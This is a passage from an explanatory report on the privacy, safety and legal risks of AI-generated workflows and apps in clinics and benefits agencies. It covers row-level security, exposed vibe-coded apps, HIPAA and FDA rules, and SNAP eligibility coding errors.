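Finding the overdue patients requires comparing test dates for all 12,000 patients. The database can do this itself and send the workflow 40 names and the tests each patient needs. A generated workflow may instead fetch every complete record, including diagnoses and doctors' notes, then discard most of the data. The emails are the same either way, so the manager can't tell from them which version the model wrote.

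The workflow's login is a bigger problem than its query. If the manager connected the workflow with their own login, it can open every record, even if the current query needs only a few. Under least privilege, the workflow would have its own account with access only to the records it needs, but a small clinic may have nobody who knows how to set one up.

The manager asked for "a list of patients" and probably meant each clinician's own patients. Without a filter for who treats whom, all eight clinicians get all 40 names. If each patient has one clinician, 280 of the 320 entries in those emails are about somebody else's patient. The name of a test can also reveal a diagnosis. An HIV viral load test means that the patient has HIV, and a lithium test suggests treatment for bipolar disorder. A clinician might find a neighbour on the list and learn about their condition this way.

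Some clinics share patients and would want everyone to see the full list, but nobody made that choice here. Adding the filter can also drop patients from every list if their records name no clinician, perhaps because their doctor has left. The workflow needs to send those patients' names to someone, such as the manager.

### Two patients with the same name

The laboratory uses its own patient numbers, so the code step matches patients by name and date of birth. The clinic has two patients called Maria Garcia who were born on the same day. One had her blood test last week, and the other is a year overdue. The workflow finds the recent result and treats both women as tested. The overdue patient never appears on a list, and no step returns an error.

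If the manager later asks for the email to include the latest result, a clinician could read one woman's result under the other's name. That would disclose one patient's data and could lead to the wrong treatment for the other.

Matching can also miss a record that belongs to the patient. If the clinic knows a patient as Katherine and the laboratory knows her as Kate, the workflow finds no result and lists her as overdue. This mistake leads only to an unnecessary phone call. A looser rule, such as matching on surname and birth date, would find Kate's result but confuse twins who share a surname.

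A tester who makes up a dozen patients will probably give them a dozen different names, so the test won't show whether the workflow confuses patients who share a name. A safer workflow would match on a number both systems hold, such as the clinic's patient number printed on each laboratory order, and ask a person whenever it found more than one possible match.

### Copies in logs and AI services

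Workflow platforms commonly save the data from each step so that the owner can trace errors. If this workflow fetches all 12,000 full records every weekday and the platform keeps its logs for 30 days, the logs will hold about 264,000 copies of patient records. Anyone who can open the run history can read them, including a contractor who has no login for the records database. The clinic may have restricted access to that database but overlooked the logs.

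The model step makes another copy of the data by sending whatever it receives from the previous step to an outside AI company. If the code step passes on complete records, the company gets them too, even though writing the message requires only names and tests. A fixed template could produce the message without sending the company anything.

Patient data can also leave the clinic before the workflow goes live, for example when a builder pastes real records into a chat to show the AI model why a search is failing. Help Net Security's *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (2026) reports a survey of healthcare leaders by Paubox, a company that sells email software to the sector. In the survey, 93% said coding assistants receive real patients' data at least sometimes during building, testing or debugging, and seven in ten said this happens frequently or usually.

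Nearly nine in ten also said that their security or compliance teams always or usually check AI-written code that handles patient data before deployment. Seven in ten had found an AI-built tool handling such data without the knowledge of IT or security staff. Both answers can be true, because reviewers see only the code that people submit. About half said AI-generated code had contributed to exposing patient data or storing it insecurely. These are leaders' impressions, and Paubox benefits if they are worried, but few other figures cover health care specifically.

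Paubox recommends testing only with made-up data, which should be easy to generate with AI tools. In *Bad Vibes*, the campaign group Privacy International describes having an experienced developer build a health app with an AI coding tool, which produced thirty days of plausible patient records by itself. The app's login worked, but the tool had stored passwords without a standard protection against cracking. It had also given administrators access to users' aggregated data by default, though nobody had asked for this.

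### How row-level security works

Most of the exposures in the clinic's workflow happen because the generated code leaves out a limit. Row-level security sets one such limit in the database, so it applies even if the code omits it. *Row Security Policies*, in the manual for the open-source database PostgreSQL, explains the mechanism.

A patient table has one row per patient. By default, PostgreSQL lets any account with permission to read a table read all of its rows, which is how one account can see 12,000 patients. An administrator can turn on row-level security and write policies, which are conditions such as "the clinician named in this row is the user who is asking". PostgreSQL checks the policies for each row before it applies the query's own conditions. With that policy in place, a clinician's account that requests every patient gets only that clinician's patients. If the administrator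 turns on row-level security but writes no policy, ordinary accounts get no rows.

Superusers, the accounts with full control of the database, always bypass the policies. So does the account that owns the table, unless the owner chooses otherwise. A generated workflow that signs in with one of these accounts can read every record in the table.

The 7 a.m. schedule makes this more likely. Nobody is signed in at that hour, so a policy that compares each row with the current user gives the workflow an empty list. The quickest fix is to connect an account that bypasses the policies. A better design runs the query eight times, each time as an account limited to one clinician's patients.

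Row-level security restricts rows, so it doesn't hide a patient's notes from an account that may read that patient's row. PostgreSQL has separate permissions for columns, which could let the workflow read test dates but not notes. A faulty policy can also go unnoticed, because PostgreSQL leaves out the rows a user may not see and reports no error. If the clinic's policy wrongly excluded patients of part-time doctors, the morning list would just be shorter. The PostgreSQL manual describes the same danger for backups, along with a setting that returns an error when a policy would filter out any rows.

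### A login page in front of an open database

Suppose the manager gets tired of the emails and asks an app builder for a web page where clinicians can sign in and see the list. The page asks for a password, rejects wrong ones, and shows the list after a correct one. The manager tries all this and concludes that the page is secure.

The code that checks the password may run in the visitor's own browser. The browser downloads that code with the page, along with the database's address and a key for contacting it. Normally, the page checks the password and then uses the key to request the data. But a visitor can copy the address and key and send the request directly. If the database accepts any request that includes the key, the visitor can get the data without the password.

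MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the mistake of relying on the browser to enforce security checks. Attackers can change or remove the checks in their browser, so the server has to repeat every one. Browser checks are still useful for telling an honest user that they mistyped their password.

Many app builders store data with Supabase, a company that runs PostgreSQL databases for other people's apps. Supabase's *Securing your data* says the key in the browser is safe to expose if row-level security is on and the app's policies are sound. The company also issues secret keys that bypass row-level security, so a generated page that includes one gives every visitor access to the whole database, even if the policies are sound.

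Until 2026, each new table in the standard part of a Supabase database was reachable over the web by default as soon as it was created. Supabase (2026) explains that this was convenient when a person reviewed each change and turned on row-level security, but that AI tools now also create tables, often without anyone reviewing the change. On 30 May the company began keeping new tables in new projects closed until the builder opens them, and it planned to extend this to existing projects on 30 October. Existing tables keep their current permissions, so a patient table left open in 2025 would stay open.

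The problem was public by then. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of known security flaws, reports that row-level security in apps built with Lovable up to mid-April 2025 was too weak to stop strangers from reading or changing the apps' database tables. Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that customers accept responsibility for protecting their apps' data. The weakness is common in AI-built software. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found faulty access control in 64% of the apps it examined.

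### A medical practice that built its own patient system

In late March 2026, Tobias Brunner, a Swiss software engineer, described a case on his personal blog. *Une vidéo YouTube a convaincu un médecin d'utiliser l'IA*, an article in French, retells it. During an appointment, Brunner's practitioner mentioned seeing a video about how easily anyone can now make software with AI. The practitioner had then used a coding agent to build a patient management system, loaded all the practice's existing records into it, and put it on the internet. The system also recorded consultations and sent the audio to two AI services, which returned summaries.

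Brunner could read and change all the patient data within thirty minutes of looking at the system. The application was a single web page file connected to a hosted database with no access rules or row-level security. All the access checks ran in the browser, so one typed command was enough to get the records. With the same access, a stranger could have deleted a patient's allergy from the file.

The data was stored on a server in the United States without a data processing agreement, which sets out what a host may do with the data. According to the article, the practice had never told patients about the system or the recordings. The system would have looked fine to the practitioner, who could sign in, find patients and read the summaries.

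Brunner reported the problem to the practitioner and got a warm reply that he thought an AI model had written. The practitioner promised immediate action, which consisted of adding basic password protection and replacing some access keys. Those changes could keep strangers out if the server checked the password, but anyone who signed in could still reach every record, and the consultations would still go to the AI companies.

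The account comes only from Brunner, who didn't name the practice, so outsiders can't check it. He doesn't report that anyone else found the data, so the case shows exposure but not theft. It is still clearer evidence about generated code than the Moonwell loss, where Claude's part in the error is uncertain. Here a coding agent reportedly wrote the system from the practitioner's description, and nobody with security experience looked at it before it held real records.

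### How many apps are open

Several security firms have scanned the web to count exposed apps. In May 2026, Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* reported that a scan by Red Access, an Israeli firm, found about 380,000 publicly accessible items, such as apps and files, made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. Axios says about 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. But in an article it contributed to The Hacker News (2026), Red Access says that about 5,000 looked corporate and that more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data. TechTarget's *Research shows the vibe coding security crisis CIOs can't ignore* gives the same split, so the lower figure, roughly one in 200 of the items found, is probably right.

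Axios verified several exposed apps, including a health company's internal app with details of clinical trials across the UK and one that showed a Brazilian bank's internal financial information. The worst health examples come from Red Access, and Axios does not list them among the apps it checked. They include a hospital app with summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, and conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children. eWeek's *Thousands of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Apps May Expose Sensitive Medical, Business Data* (2026) says WIRED reported that some apps appeared to contain hospital work assignments and chatbot logs with customers' names and contact details.

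Red Access sells software for monitoring this kind of activity, and its article ends by offering a free audit. The platforms disputed its findings. Base44 and Lovable told Axios that the firm had not given them the web addresses they needed to investigate, and Base44 said that owners had deliberately made two of the apps public. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said it was "expected behavior" that people could open public apps. Researchers told Axios that some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting. Some of the exposed apps went offline after their owners learned of the exposure, which suggests that those owners hadn't meant to publish them.

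Two scans published in November found similar problems. Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* reports that the German security firm Crissy Field scanned Lovable projects that store their data with Supabase. Its researchers sent only read requests, using the key each site gives to every visitor. ID.nl's *Meer dan 35.000 met Grok gemaakte apps open op internet*, a Dutch report, describes how the security firm Claroc scanned apps made with xAI's Grok.

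| Firm (2026) | What it examined | Open without a login | Sensitive data found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Access (May) | About 380,000 public apps and files from several platforms | All of them, since it looked only for public ones | More than 2,000 apps |
| Crissy Field (November) | 34,545 Lovable projects that use Supabase | 24,664 returned database records | Email addresses on 7,403 sites |
| Claroc (November) | 37,571 live apps made with Grok | 35,578 | An estimated 650 to 800 apps with data not meant for outsiders |

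The alarming figures for open apps mean little by themselves, because many of the Grok apps were games or calculators that needed no login, and a shop's database is supposed to show its products to anyone. The last column is a better guide to harm. The apps Claroc found included one with an intensive-care patient's medical data and another with a list of more than 3,500 staff at a hospital organization.

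Claroc also tested the login that Grok wrote for one of the firm's own trial apps. Anyone with a Google account could sign in and then read, change or delete the data. A manager who tested the login with their own account would have seen it work and missed the flaw.

None of these scans shows how many clinics run generated workflows that expose patients, because a scan finds only what is open to the public web. It would miss the 280 unnecessary entries in the clinicians' emails and the patient records in the run logs.

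### A false diagnosis and a real appointment

A workflow can also protect its data well and still harm a patient by acting on a false record. In 2025 a healthy London man in his mid-twenties, who did not have diabetes, received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening. At a blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and went through his notes with him (Nolan, 2025, *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*).

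The diabetes diagnosis came from a summary labelled "generated by Annie AI", a tool from Anima Health that summarizes incoming documents for doctors' practices in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The summary appeared around the time he went to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but didn't mention tonsillitis. It described chest pain and probable heart disease, along with type 2 diabetes and a list of medicines with doses. It gave the sender as "Health Hospital" at "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

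Dr Matthew Noble, an NHS representative, called the incident a one-off human error. He said the tool only suggests a summary, and a person has to review every document before filing it. In this case a member of staff had noticed the mistakes and begun correcting them, but was distracted and saved the original version. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such human errors are fairly inevitable when the AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

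Annie is a commercial product that uses an AI model to read documents, so this case shows what can go wrong when a workflow relies on a model for one of its steps. It is not evidence about AI-generated code. Nolan could only presume that the false summary led to the invitation, but that is the obvious explanation, since patients with diabetes in the UK get this screening every year. A rule that invites everyone with a diabetes diagnosis would have worked correctly here, even though the diagnosis was false. Checking the sender against a list of real hospitals would probably have stopped the summary earlier, but it wouldn't catch a false diagnosis under a real hospital's name.

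In the clinic's workflow, the same false entry would put the man on the morning list for a diabetes blood test, where he would stay until someone corrected his record or gave him an unnecessary test. He was well placed to notice the mistake because he was young, healthy and already due to see a nurse. An older patient with several conditions might have accepted the letter. If the summary had left out a real diabetes diagnosis, the patient would have received no letter to question.

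## What do health rules require of software that handles patient records?

A US clinic that builds its own patient list has the same basic privacy duties as a hospital that buys a record system. These duties come mainly from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) and the rules issued under it by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The Privacy Rule limits who may use and receive protected health information, which is health data linked to an identifiable person. The Security Rule requires safeguards for that data in electronic form, and the Breach Notification Rule governs whom the clinic must tell after a breach. All three rules apply whether a person or an AI model wrote the software.

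HIPAA applies to health plans, to firms that process billing data, to providers that send insurers standard electronic transactions such as claims, and to vendors that handle patient data for any of these. A practice that takes only cash may fall outside it, although state privacy laws may still apply. The Security Rule lets a small practice choose measures that suit its size and budget, but the practice still has all the duties below. The section numbers are from Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

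### Risk analysis

Section 164.308(a)(1) requires an accurate and thorough assessment of the risks to all the electronic patient data a practice holds. For the clinic manager's morning list of overdue patients, somebody has to trace the data through the records database, the laboratory's system, the workflow platform's run logs, the AI company whose model writes the message, and eight inboxes. A manager who created the workflow by typing one sentence may not know that the logs exist.

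The assessment has to cover the accuracy and availability of the data as well as its secrecy. It therefore has to include the risks that the workflow confuses two patients with the same name and birth date, or that it stops and nobody notices. The clinic must then reduce the risks to a reasonable level, and section 164.308(a)(8) requires it to evaluate its safeguards again when its operations change. Asking the AI model for a new version of the workflow can be such a change, even if it takes ten seconds.

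### Access control and audit logs

Under section 164.312(a), a practice must allow access only to the people and "software programs" to which it has granted rights. A workflow therefore needs its own rights, and someone has to decide what they are. The same section requires a unique identifier for each user. If the workflow signs in as the manager, the database's log will show the manager opening 12,000 records at 7 a.m., and nobody will be able to tell the workflow's activity from the manager's own.

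Section 164.312(d) requires the practice to verify that whoever seeks access is who they claim to be. A password check that runs only in the visitor's browser can't do this.

The rule classes encryption as "addressable", which means a practice may use an alternative if it documents why encryption isn't reasonable and appropriate for it.

Section 164.312(b) requires a way to record and examine activity in systems that hold patient data, and section 164.308 requires staff to review those activity records regularly. An app works just as well without an audit log, so a builder who never asks for one probably won't notice that it is missing. A workflow platform's run history is a poor substitute because it records what each step did but not who later opened the patient data.

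### Minimum necessary use

Under sections 164.502(b) and 164.514(d), a practice must make reasonable efforts to use and share no more patient data than the purpose requires. This legal duty is close to the security principle of least privilege. It doesn't apply when the practice sends data to another provider for treatment, so a specialist can receive a patient's full notes. The duty also covers use by the practice's own staff, so the practice must decide which of them need which data. It may not use a patient's entire record unless it can justify doing so.

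Fetching 12,000 complete records to produce 40 names would be hard to justify. Sending all 40 names to all eight clinicians would be too, unless the clinic had decided that every clinician needs the full list.

HHS proposed exempting some disclosures for coordinating a patient's care from this limit. It dropped the proposal in November 2026 after commenters persuaded it that the change would reduce public trust in the privacy of health information, according to National Law Review's *OCR Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*.

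### A contract with every firm that handles the data

An outside firm that creates, receives, stores or transmits patient data on a practice's behalf is usually its business associate. The practice needs a written contract with the firm before sharing any data (sections 164.502(e) and 164.504(e)). The contract limits what the firm may do with the data and obliges it to protect the data and report breaches. A generated workflow can involve several such firms:

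| Firm | When the clinic needs a contract |
|---|---|
| Workflow platform | When the workflow runs on the vendor's servers, but generally not when the clinic runs the software on its own machines |
| AI company | When a model step sends it patient data, or staff paste real records into a chat |
| App builder | When it hosts the app or its data, or sees real records during building, but not when it sees only a description |
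| Database host | Always, even if the data is encrypted and the host has no key |
| Contractor | When the contractor can see live data |

AI companies generally offer these contracts for business products but not for consumer accounts. The same model can therefore be lawful or unlawful to use depending on the account, and the workflow's diagram won't show which account it uses.

In 2012 Phoenix Cardiac Surgery, a small practice in Arizona, agreed to pay HHS $100,000 after it posted patients' appointments on an internet calendar that anyone could open. The practice had no adequate risk analysis and no contracts with the companies that provided its calendar and email. A clinic manager using an AI app builder could easily repeat each of these failures.

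### Breach notice

Under section 164.402, HHS presumes that any use or disclosure the Privacy Rule doesn't permit is a breach, unless the practice shows a low probability that the data was compromised. The practice must weigh what the data was, who received it, whether anyone viewed or acquired it, and how far the practice has reduced the risk. As an exception, an inadvertent disclosure between two people at the same practice is not a breach if both are authorized to see patient data and neither misuses it. The unnecessary names in the clinicians' emails probably fall under that exception, even if sending them broke the minimum-necessary rule.

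An open database is much worse. Suppose the clinic finds that strangers could have read its records for three months. Good logs may let it show that nobody did, but otherwise it has little evidence to rebut the presumption of a breach and may have to write to all 12,000 patients. Encrypting the disk wouldn't help, because the database decrypts the records for anyone who can query it. A US practice with a system like the one Tobias Brunner found would be in this position.

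The practice must tell patients about a breach without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering it (section 164.404). If the breach affects 500 people or more, the practice must also tell HHS within that time. It must tell the local news media if more than 500 of those affected live in one state. For smaller breaches, it can report to HHS once a year.

### What changed in HIPAA in 2026

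HHS proposed a much stricter HIPAA Security Rule in January 2025 but had not finalized it by early December 2026, so the existing rule still governs. In July 2026 the government's regulatory agenda moved the expected date for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Agenda dates are estimates and don't bind the agency, as Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) points out.

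The proposal would make encryption mandatory with few exceptions, require a second proof of identity at login, and make practices keep a written inventory of their technology. The inventory alone might uncover many forgotten workflows. Some of the requirements are vague. Encryption would have to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards", but the proposal doesn't name any, according to *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), a post by the EHR Association, a trade group for makers of electronic record systems. That would make it hard for a practice manager to check whether generated code meets the requirement.

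HHS published final changes to the HIPAA Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026, and practices must comply with most of them by 19 July 2027, according to National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy* (2026). The changes cut the deadline for giving patients their records from 30 days to 15, with one possible extension of up to 30 days. A practice that saves visit summaries in a homemade app may have to find and export those too, so the app needs a way to do so.

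Practices have more time to update their contracts with business associates. A qualifying contract that predates the rule can stand until the practice renews or changes it on or after 19 July 2027, or until 18 January 2028, whichever comes first. The amendments must be in writing, so a clause that automatically updates the contract when HIPAA changes isn't enough, according to National Law Review's *Focus on Access to PHI* (2026).

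### When a workflow becomes a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be one. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that the agency published and then reissued in January 2026, explains how it reads the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

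- It doesn't analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from monitors.
- It works from medical information, such as diagnoses, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets the professional check the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The clinic's morning list can meet all four criteria. One of the FDA's examples of software that isn't a device reminds clinicians to order HbA1c tests, which measure average blood sugar, for patients with diabetes. The software uses the diagnosis and the date of the last test, and follows practice guidelines.

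A bare list of names would be a weak candidate, though, because the clinician couldn't tell why each patient was on it. The FDA recommends a plain description of the method and its validation, the relevant facts about each patient, and a note of any missing data. An entry might read "Diabetes; last HbA1c 14 months ago; guideline interval 6 months; laboratory record matched by name only". The last phrase might prompt a clinician to check the match. This information is easy to produce when a fixed rule picks the patients. If a general-purpose AI model decides who is overdue, the clinic would have to explain how the model makes that judgement and how it was validated, which few clinics could do.

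Explaining a list well doesn't help a clinician notice a patient who is missing from it. The FDA calls it an error of omission when someone fails to act because the software didn't prompt them.

Now suppose the manager asks for a second workflow: "Text the doctor on duty when a patient's results look like sepsis." Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs urgent treatment. This workflow is a device, because it gives a specific diagnosis or directive and the doctor has little time to question it. Printing the full formula in the text message wouldn't change that, because the FDA doesn't consider software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth condition.

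The time frame of a prediction also affects FDA oversight, as in two examples from *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, slides from an FDA briefing (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). Software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test gives one specific output, so it fails the third condition. But under a new leniency in the 2026 guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against it if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. If the same software predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours, the FDA treats it as a device and intends to oversee it.

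Two small edits, each taking one more sentence in the chat, could bring the clinic's first workflow closer to FDA regulation. The manager might ask it to send its recommendations straight to patients, but software that recommends care to patients doesn't qualify for the exclusion. Under older policies, the FDA leaves many low-risk patient tools alone, so a simple reminder would probably cause no trouble, but advice on changing a dose might. Or the manager might add a step in which an AI model analyzes patients' photographs of their rashes. That fails the first condition, because the FDA counts any image as medical when software analyzes it for a medical purpose.

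Under a separate FDA policy, licensed practitioners don't count as device manufacturers if they make device software solely for use in their own practice and don't promote it to others. A contractor who sells the same sepsis alert to ten clinics doesn't qualify. The exemption depends on who distributes the software, not on whether it works.

### Discrimination by decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, including most practices that take Medicare or Medicaid. Section 92.210 of a 2024 HHS rule applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers anything a practice uses to support clinical decisions, from an AI model to a paper flowchart, so it includes fixed rules that the FDA and bank regulators would leave out of their definitions.

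Since May 2025, practices have had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether such tools use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. A generated workflow could easily use one of these inputs without the builder's knowledge. Suppose the manager asks for a list of patients whose kidney function is below 60, and the AI model reproduces a 2009 formula that was standard for years and is common in the medical literature. That formula multiplies the result by 1.159 for Black patients, so a Black patient who would score 55 without the adjustment scores 64 and is left off the list. The formula's 2021 successor does not use race. A person who knows to look for the multiplier can find it in the code in seconds.

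The duty to look for discrimination does not cover every case, because a tool can discriminate without using any of the listed characteristics as an input. For example, if a step that matches laboratory results to patients fails on "Núñez" because the laboratory writes "Nunez", Hispanic patients may miss follow-up more often.

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the 2024 rule's provisions on gender identity, but the ruling didn't concern the section on decision tools. The Trump administration has taken a narrower view of discrimination law elsewhere, as in the lending rules, so it may not enforce that section strictly.

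### Less transparency from record systems

A medical practice that buys its software is about to lose a source of information about the predictive tools in it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, sets the criteria for certifying electronic record systems. Under the HTI-1 rule, companies that supplied predictive tools with a certified system had to give users what ONC called an AI "model card", according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The card included details such as the data behind the tool and how its developer had tested it for accuracy and fairness.

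On 28 October 2026 ONC published a rule, HTI-5, that ends the model card requirement on 28 December. HTI-5 also ends the duties to manage the risks of predictive tools and to disclose the sources behind rules based on medical evidence, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC removed 14 of the program's 60 criteria, fewer than the 34 it had proposed, and kept every one on privacy and security.

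ONC also did not adopt a proposed clarification that automated processes, including autonomous AI systems, count as means of accessing and using health information under the rules that bar companies from blocking its exchange. Another proposal, HTI-6, could come before the end of 2026, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

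The model card would never have covered the clinic's own workflow, because certification is voluntary and applies to companies that submit their products. But a practice that replaces its certified system with a homemade one could lose some Medicare payments. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) explains that Medicare ties some payments to the use of certified technology. Medicare has often excused small practices from that part of its scoring, but a practice should check whether it is excused before it switches. The same article advises companies that make predictive tools to review what they still owe under customer contracts, FDA rules and non-discrimination law.

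The change makes section 1557 harder to comply with. A practice must still make reasonable efforts to learn whether a tool it buys uses race or age, but from late December suppliers no longer have to disclose this to be certified.

### Limits on automated coverage refusals

An employee of a health insurer could type into an AI tool, "Approve up to 17 days of rehabilitation after a hip fracture and refuse the rest." The resulting workflow would treat a patient with an infected wound the same as one who was ready to go home.

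Federal rules limit how Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, can use software to refuse care. Under section 422.101(c) of Title 42, a plan must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual's circumstances, including their medical history, physician's recommendations and clinical notes. Under section 422.566(d), a physician or other suitable professional with expertise in the kind of care at issue must review a refusal on medical grounds before the plan issues it. In February 2024 the Medicare agency, CMS, explained that plans may use algorithms to help with these decisions, but may not end a patient's care based only on a predicted length of stay. CMS later proposed a further rule on AI in these plans, but left it out of the version it finalized in April 2025.

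Some states have gone further for the insurers they regulate. Since January 2025, California has barred AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other competent professional may make those decisions. Texas forbids firms that review care for insurers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. These laws generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage plans or to employers that pay their workers' claims themselves, because federal law overrides them in those cases.

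The protection patients get from having a clinician decide claims depends on how the insurer organizes the work. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, with the help of a system that matched diagnoses to approved tests. Cigna disputed the account. A physician's name was on every refusal, so a law that requires only a physician's decision might not have stopped the refusals.

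Patients have also sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that more than 90% of appealed refusals were reversed. Only a tiny share of patients appeal, and they probably have the strongest cases, so the figure isn't an error rate for all decisions. UnitedHealth has said that the tool doesn't make coverage decisions. Neither nH Predict nor Cigna's system is known to involve AI-generated code, and both cases are included here as precedents.

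### Clinical safety standards in the UK

England's NHS has a standard procedure, which the US rules lack, for assessing how health software might injure a patient, whether or not the software is a medical device. The standard DCB0129 applies to whoever makes the software, and DCB0160 applies to the organization that puts it into use. Each requires a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training, a log of hazards, and a written case that the remaining risks are acceptable. A doctors' practice that generated its own overdue-test workflow would have to meet both standards. It would need to log hazards such as "two patients share a name and birth date" and record what it had done about each. Written safeguards can still fail, as in the false diabetes diagnosis in London, where staff were already supposed to review every summary.

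## What goes wrong when generated code decides who gets benefits?

A benefits worker types, "At renewal, compare each household's income with the SNAP limits and end support if it is over." SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, is the main food-assistance program in the United States. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) publishes the income limits, and state agencies decide which households meet them. The request leaves out that SNAP has two income tests and that some households have to pass only one.

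### A renewal refused by the wrong test

The gross test compares a household's income before deductions with 130% of the federal poverty line. The net test compares its income after deductions with the poverty line itself. Most households have to pass both, but a household with a member who is disabled or at least 60 has to pass only the net test.

Suppose a 67-year-old woman lives with her 41-year-old daughter, and they renew in September 2026. That month the limits for two people in most of the country were $2,292 gross and $1,763 net. Many states use an option that lets them set a higher gross limit, but assume this one doesn't. The household's figures are invented:

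| Item | Monthly amount |
|---|---|
| Mother's Social Security | $1,150 |
| Daughter's wages | $1,250 |
| **Gross income** | **$2,400** |
| Deduct 20% of wages | −$250 |
| Deduct the standard amount for a small household | −$209 |
| Deduct the mother's medical costs above $35 | −$100 |
| Income before housing costs | $1,841 |
| Deduct housing costs ($1,500) above half of that | −$579.50 |
| **Net income** | **$1,261.50** |

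The household's net income is about $500 under the net limit, and it should get roughly $167 a month. But its gross income is $108 over the gross limit. If the generated code applies the gross test to everyone, it rejects the household at the first comparison and never calculates the deductions. The income figures and the limit are correct and every step runs without an error, but the code applies the gross test to a household that should be exempt from it.

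Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a 2025 report on experiments at Georgetown University, warns that gross income limits can change when a household member is elderly or disabled. Code that misses this will decide cases wrongly.

Suppose the office tests the workflow on 50 past renewals, and nobody in those households is disabled or 60 or older. The faulty code and the correct code give the same answer for all of them, so the workflow scores 50 out of 50. Adding an older applicant may not help. If the mother lived alone on her $1,150, she would pass both tests, and the faulty code would correctly renew her. The only cases that expose the fault are households with an older or disabled member whose gross income is over the gross limit and whose net income is under the net limit. If these make up 2% of renewals, a random sample of 50 has more than a one-in-three chance of containing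 none.

The limits also change every October. If the model wrote 2,292 into the code as a fixed number, the workflow would keep using it until someone edited it, and would refuse households with incomes between the old limit and the new one. Software can't easily pick up the new figures because USDA has published them as PDFs, which computers read poorly, as Digital Government Hub points out.

### The same kind of error in 29 states

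In 2023, state computer systems made a similar mistake with Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, and CHIP, its companion program for children. States had kept nearly everyone enrolled during the pandemic, but that spring they could start ending coverage again and had to recheck everyone's eligibility.

A state first tries to renew each person's coverage automatically, using data it already holds, such as wage records. It sends a form only if that fails. The state has to check each person separately because children can qualify at higher family incomes than adults. Suppose a state covers adults in a family of three with income up to $2,800 a month and children up to $4,500. If a mother of two earns $3,500, the system can renew both children's coverage without asking her for anything.

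The faulty systems assessed each household as a whole. If a system couldn't renew a mother's coverage automatically, it treated her children's renewals as unresolved too. If the renewal form then got lost in the post, the children lost coverage even though the state already had proof that they qualified. According to Digital Government Hub's *Implementing Benefits Eligibility + Enrollment Systems* (2025), systems in 29 states had this fault and wrongly cut off hundreds of thousands of children, as well as adults.

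People designed these systems, so the case is a precedent rather than evidence about generated code. But the error has the same structure as the one in the SNAP renewal. Even if all the income limits were correct, the families lost out because the code applied a rule to the wrong unit. A test file of people living alone would not have revealed this error either.

A striking number of states had the same fault. The pages on state systems contain no explanation for this, but states often rely on outside vendors to build these systems, and many people can independently make the same natural misreading. Agencies that ask the same few AI models to code the same rule might also end up with the same error.

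### Rules as code

Rules as code means writing laws or policy in a form that a computer can run. In its fullest form, the government publishes official code alongside the text, and every agency uses it. A state could then correct a missing exemption once, and anybody could read the code and object. Digital Government Hub found no US state that makes its eligibility code openly available, and the federal government doesn't either. Each state or its vendor therefore translates the rules into code separately.

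The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in 2008 that programmers routinely change the substance of rules when they code them into automated systems, and so make policy without intending to. The worker who typed the renewal request left the work of turning rules into code to an AI model.

Coded rules can also help check an agency's decisions. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) encodes the SNAP statute and compares it with the explanations an agency gave in 50 contested decisions from California's version of the program. This check can fail in the same way, since a missing exemption in the encoded statute would make a wrong refusal look lawful.

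### Georgetown's four experiments

The Georgetown researchers tested whether AI models could speed up the translation, using SNAP and Medicaid rules from seven states, mostly California, Georgia, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas. The three models were GPT-4o and the free web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, which then ran on GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The work ran from June 2024 to February 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the kinds of error are still useful to know.

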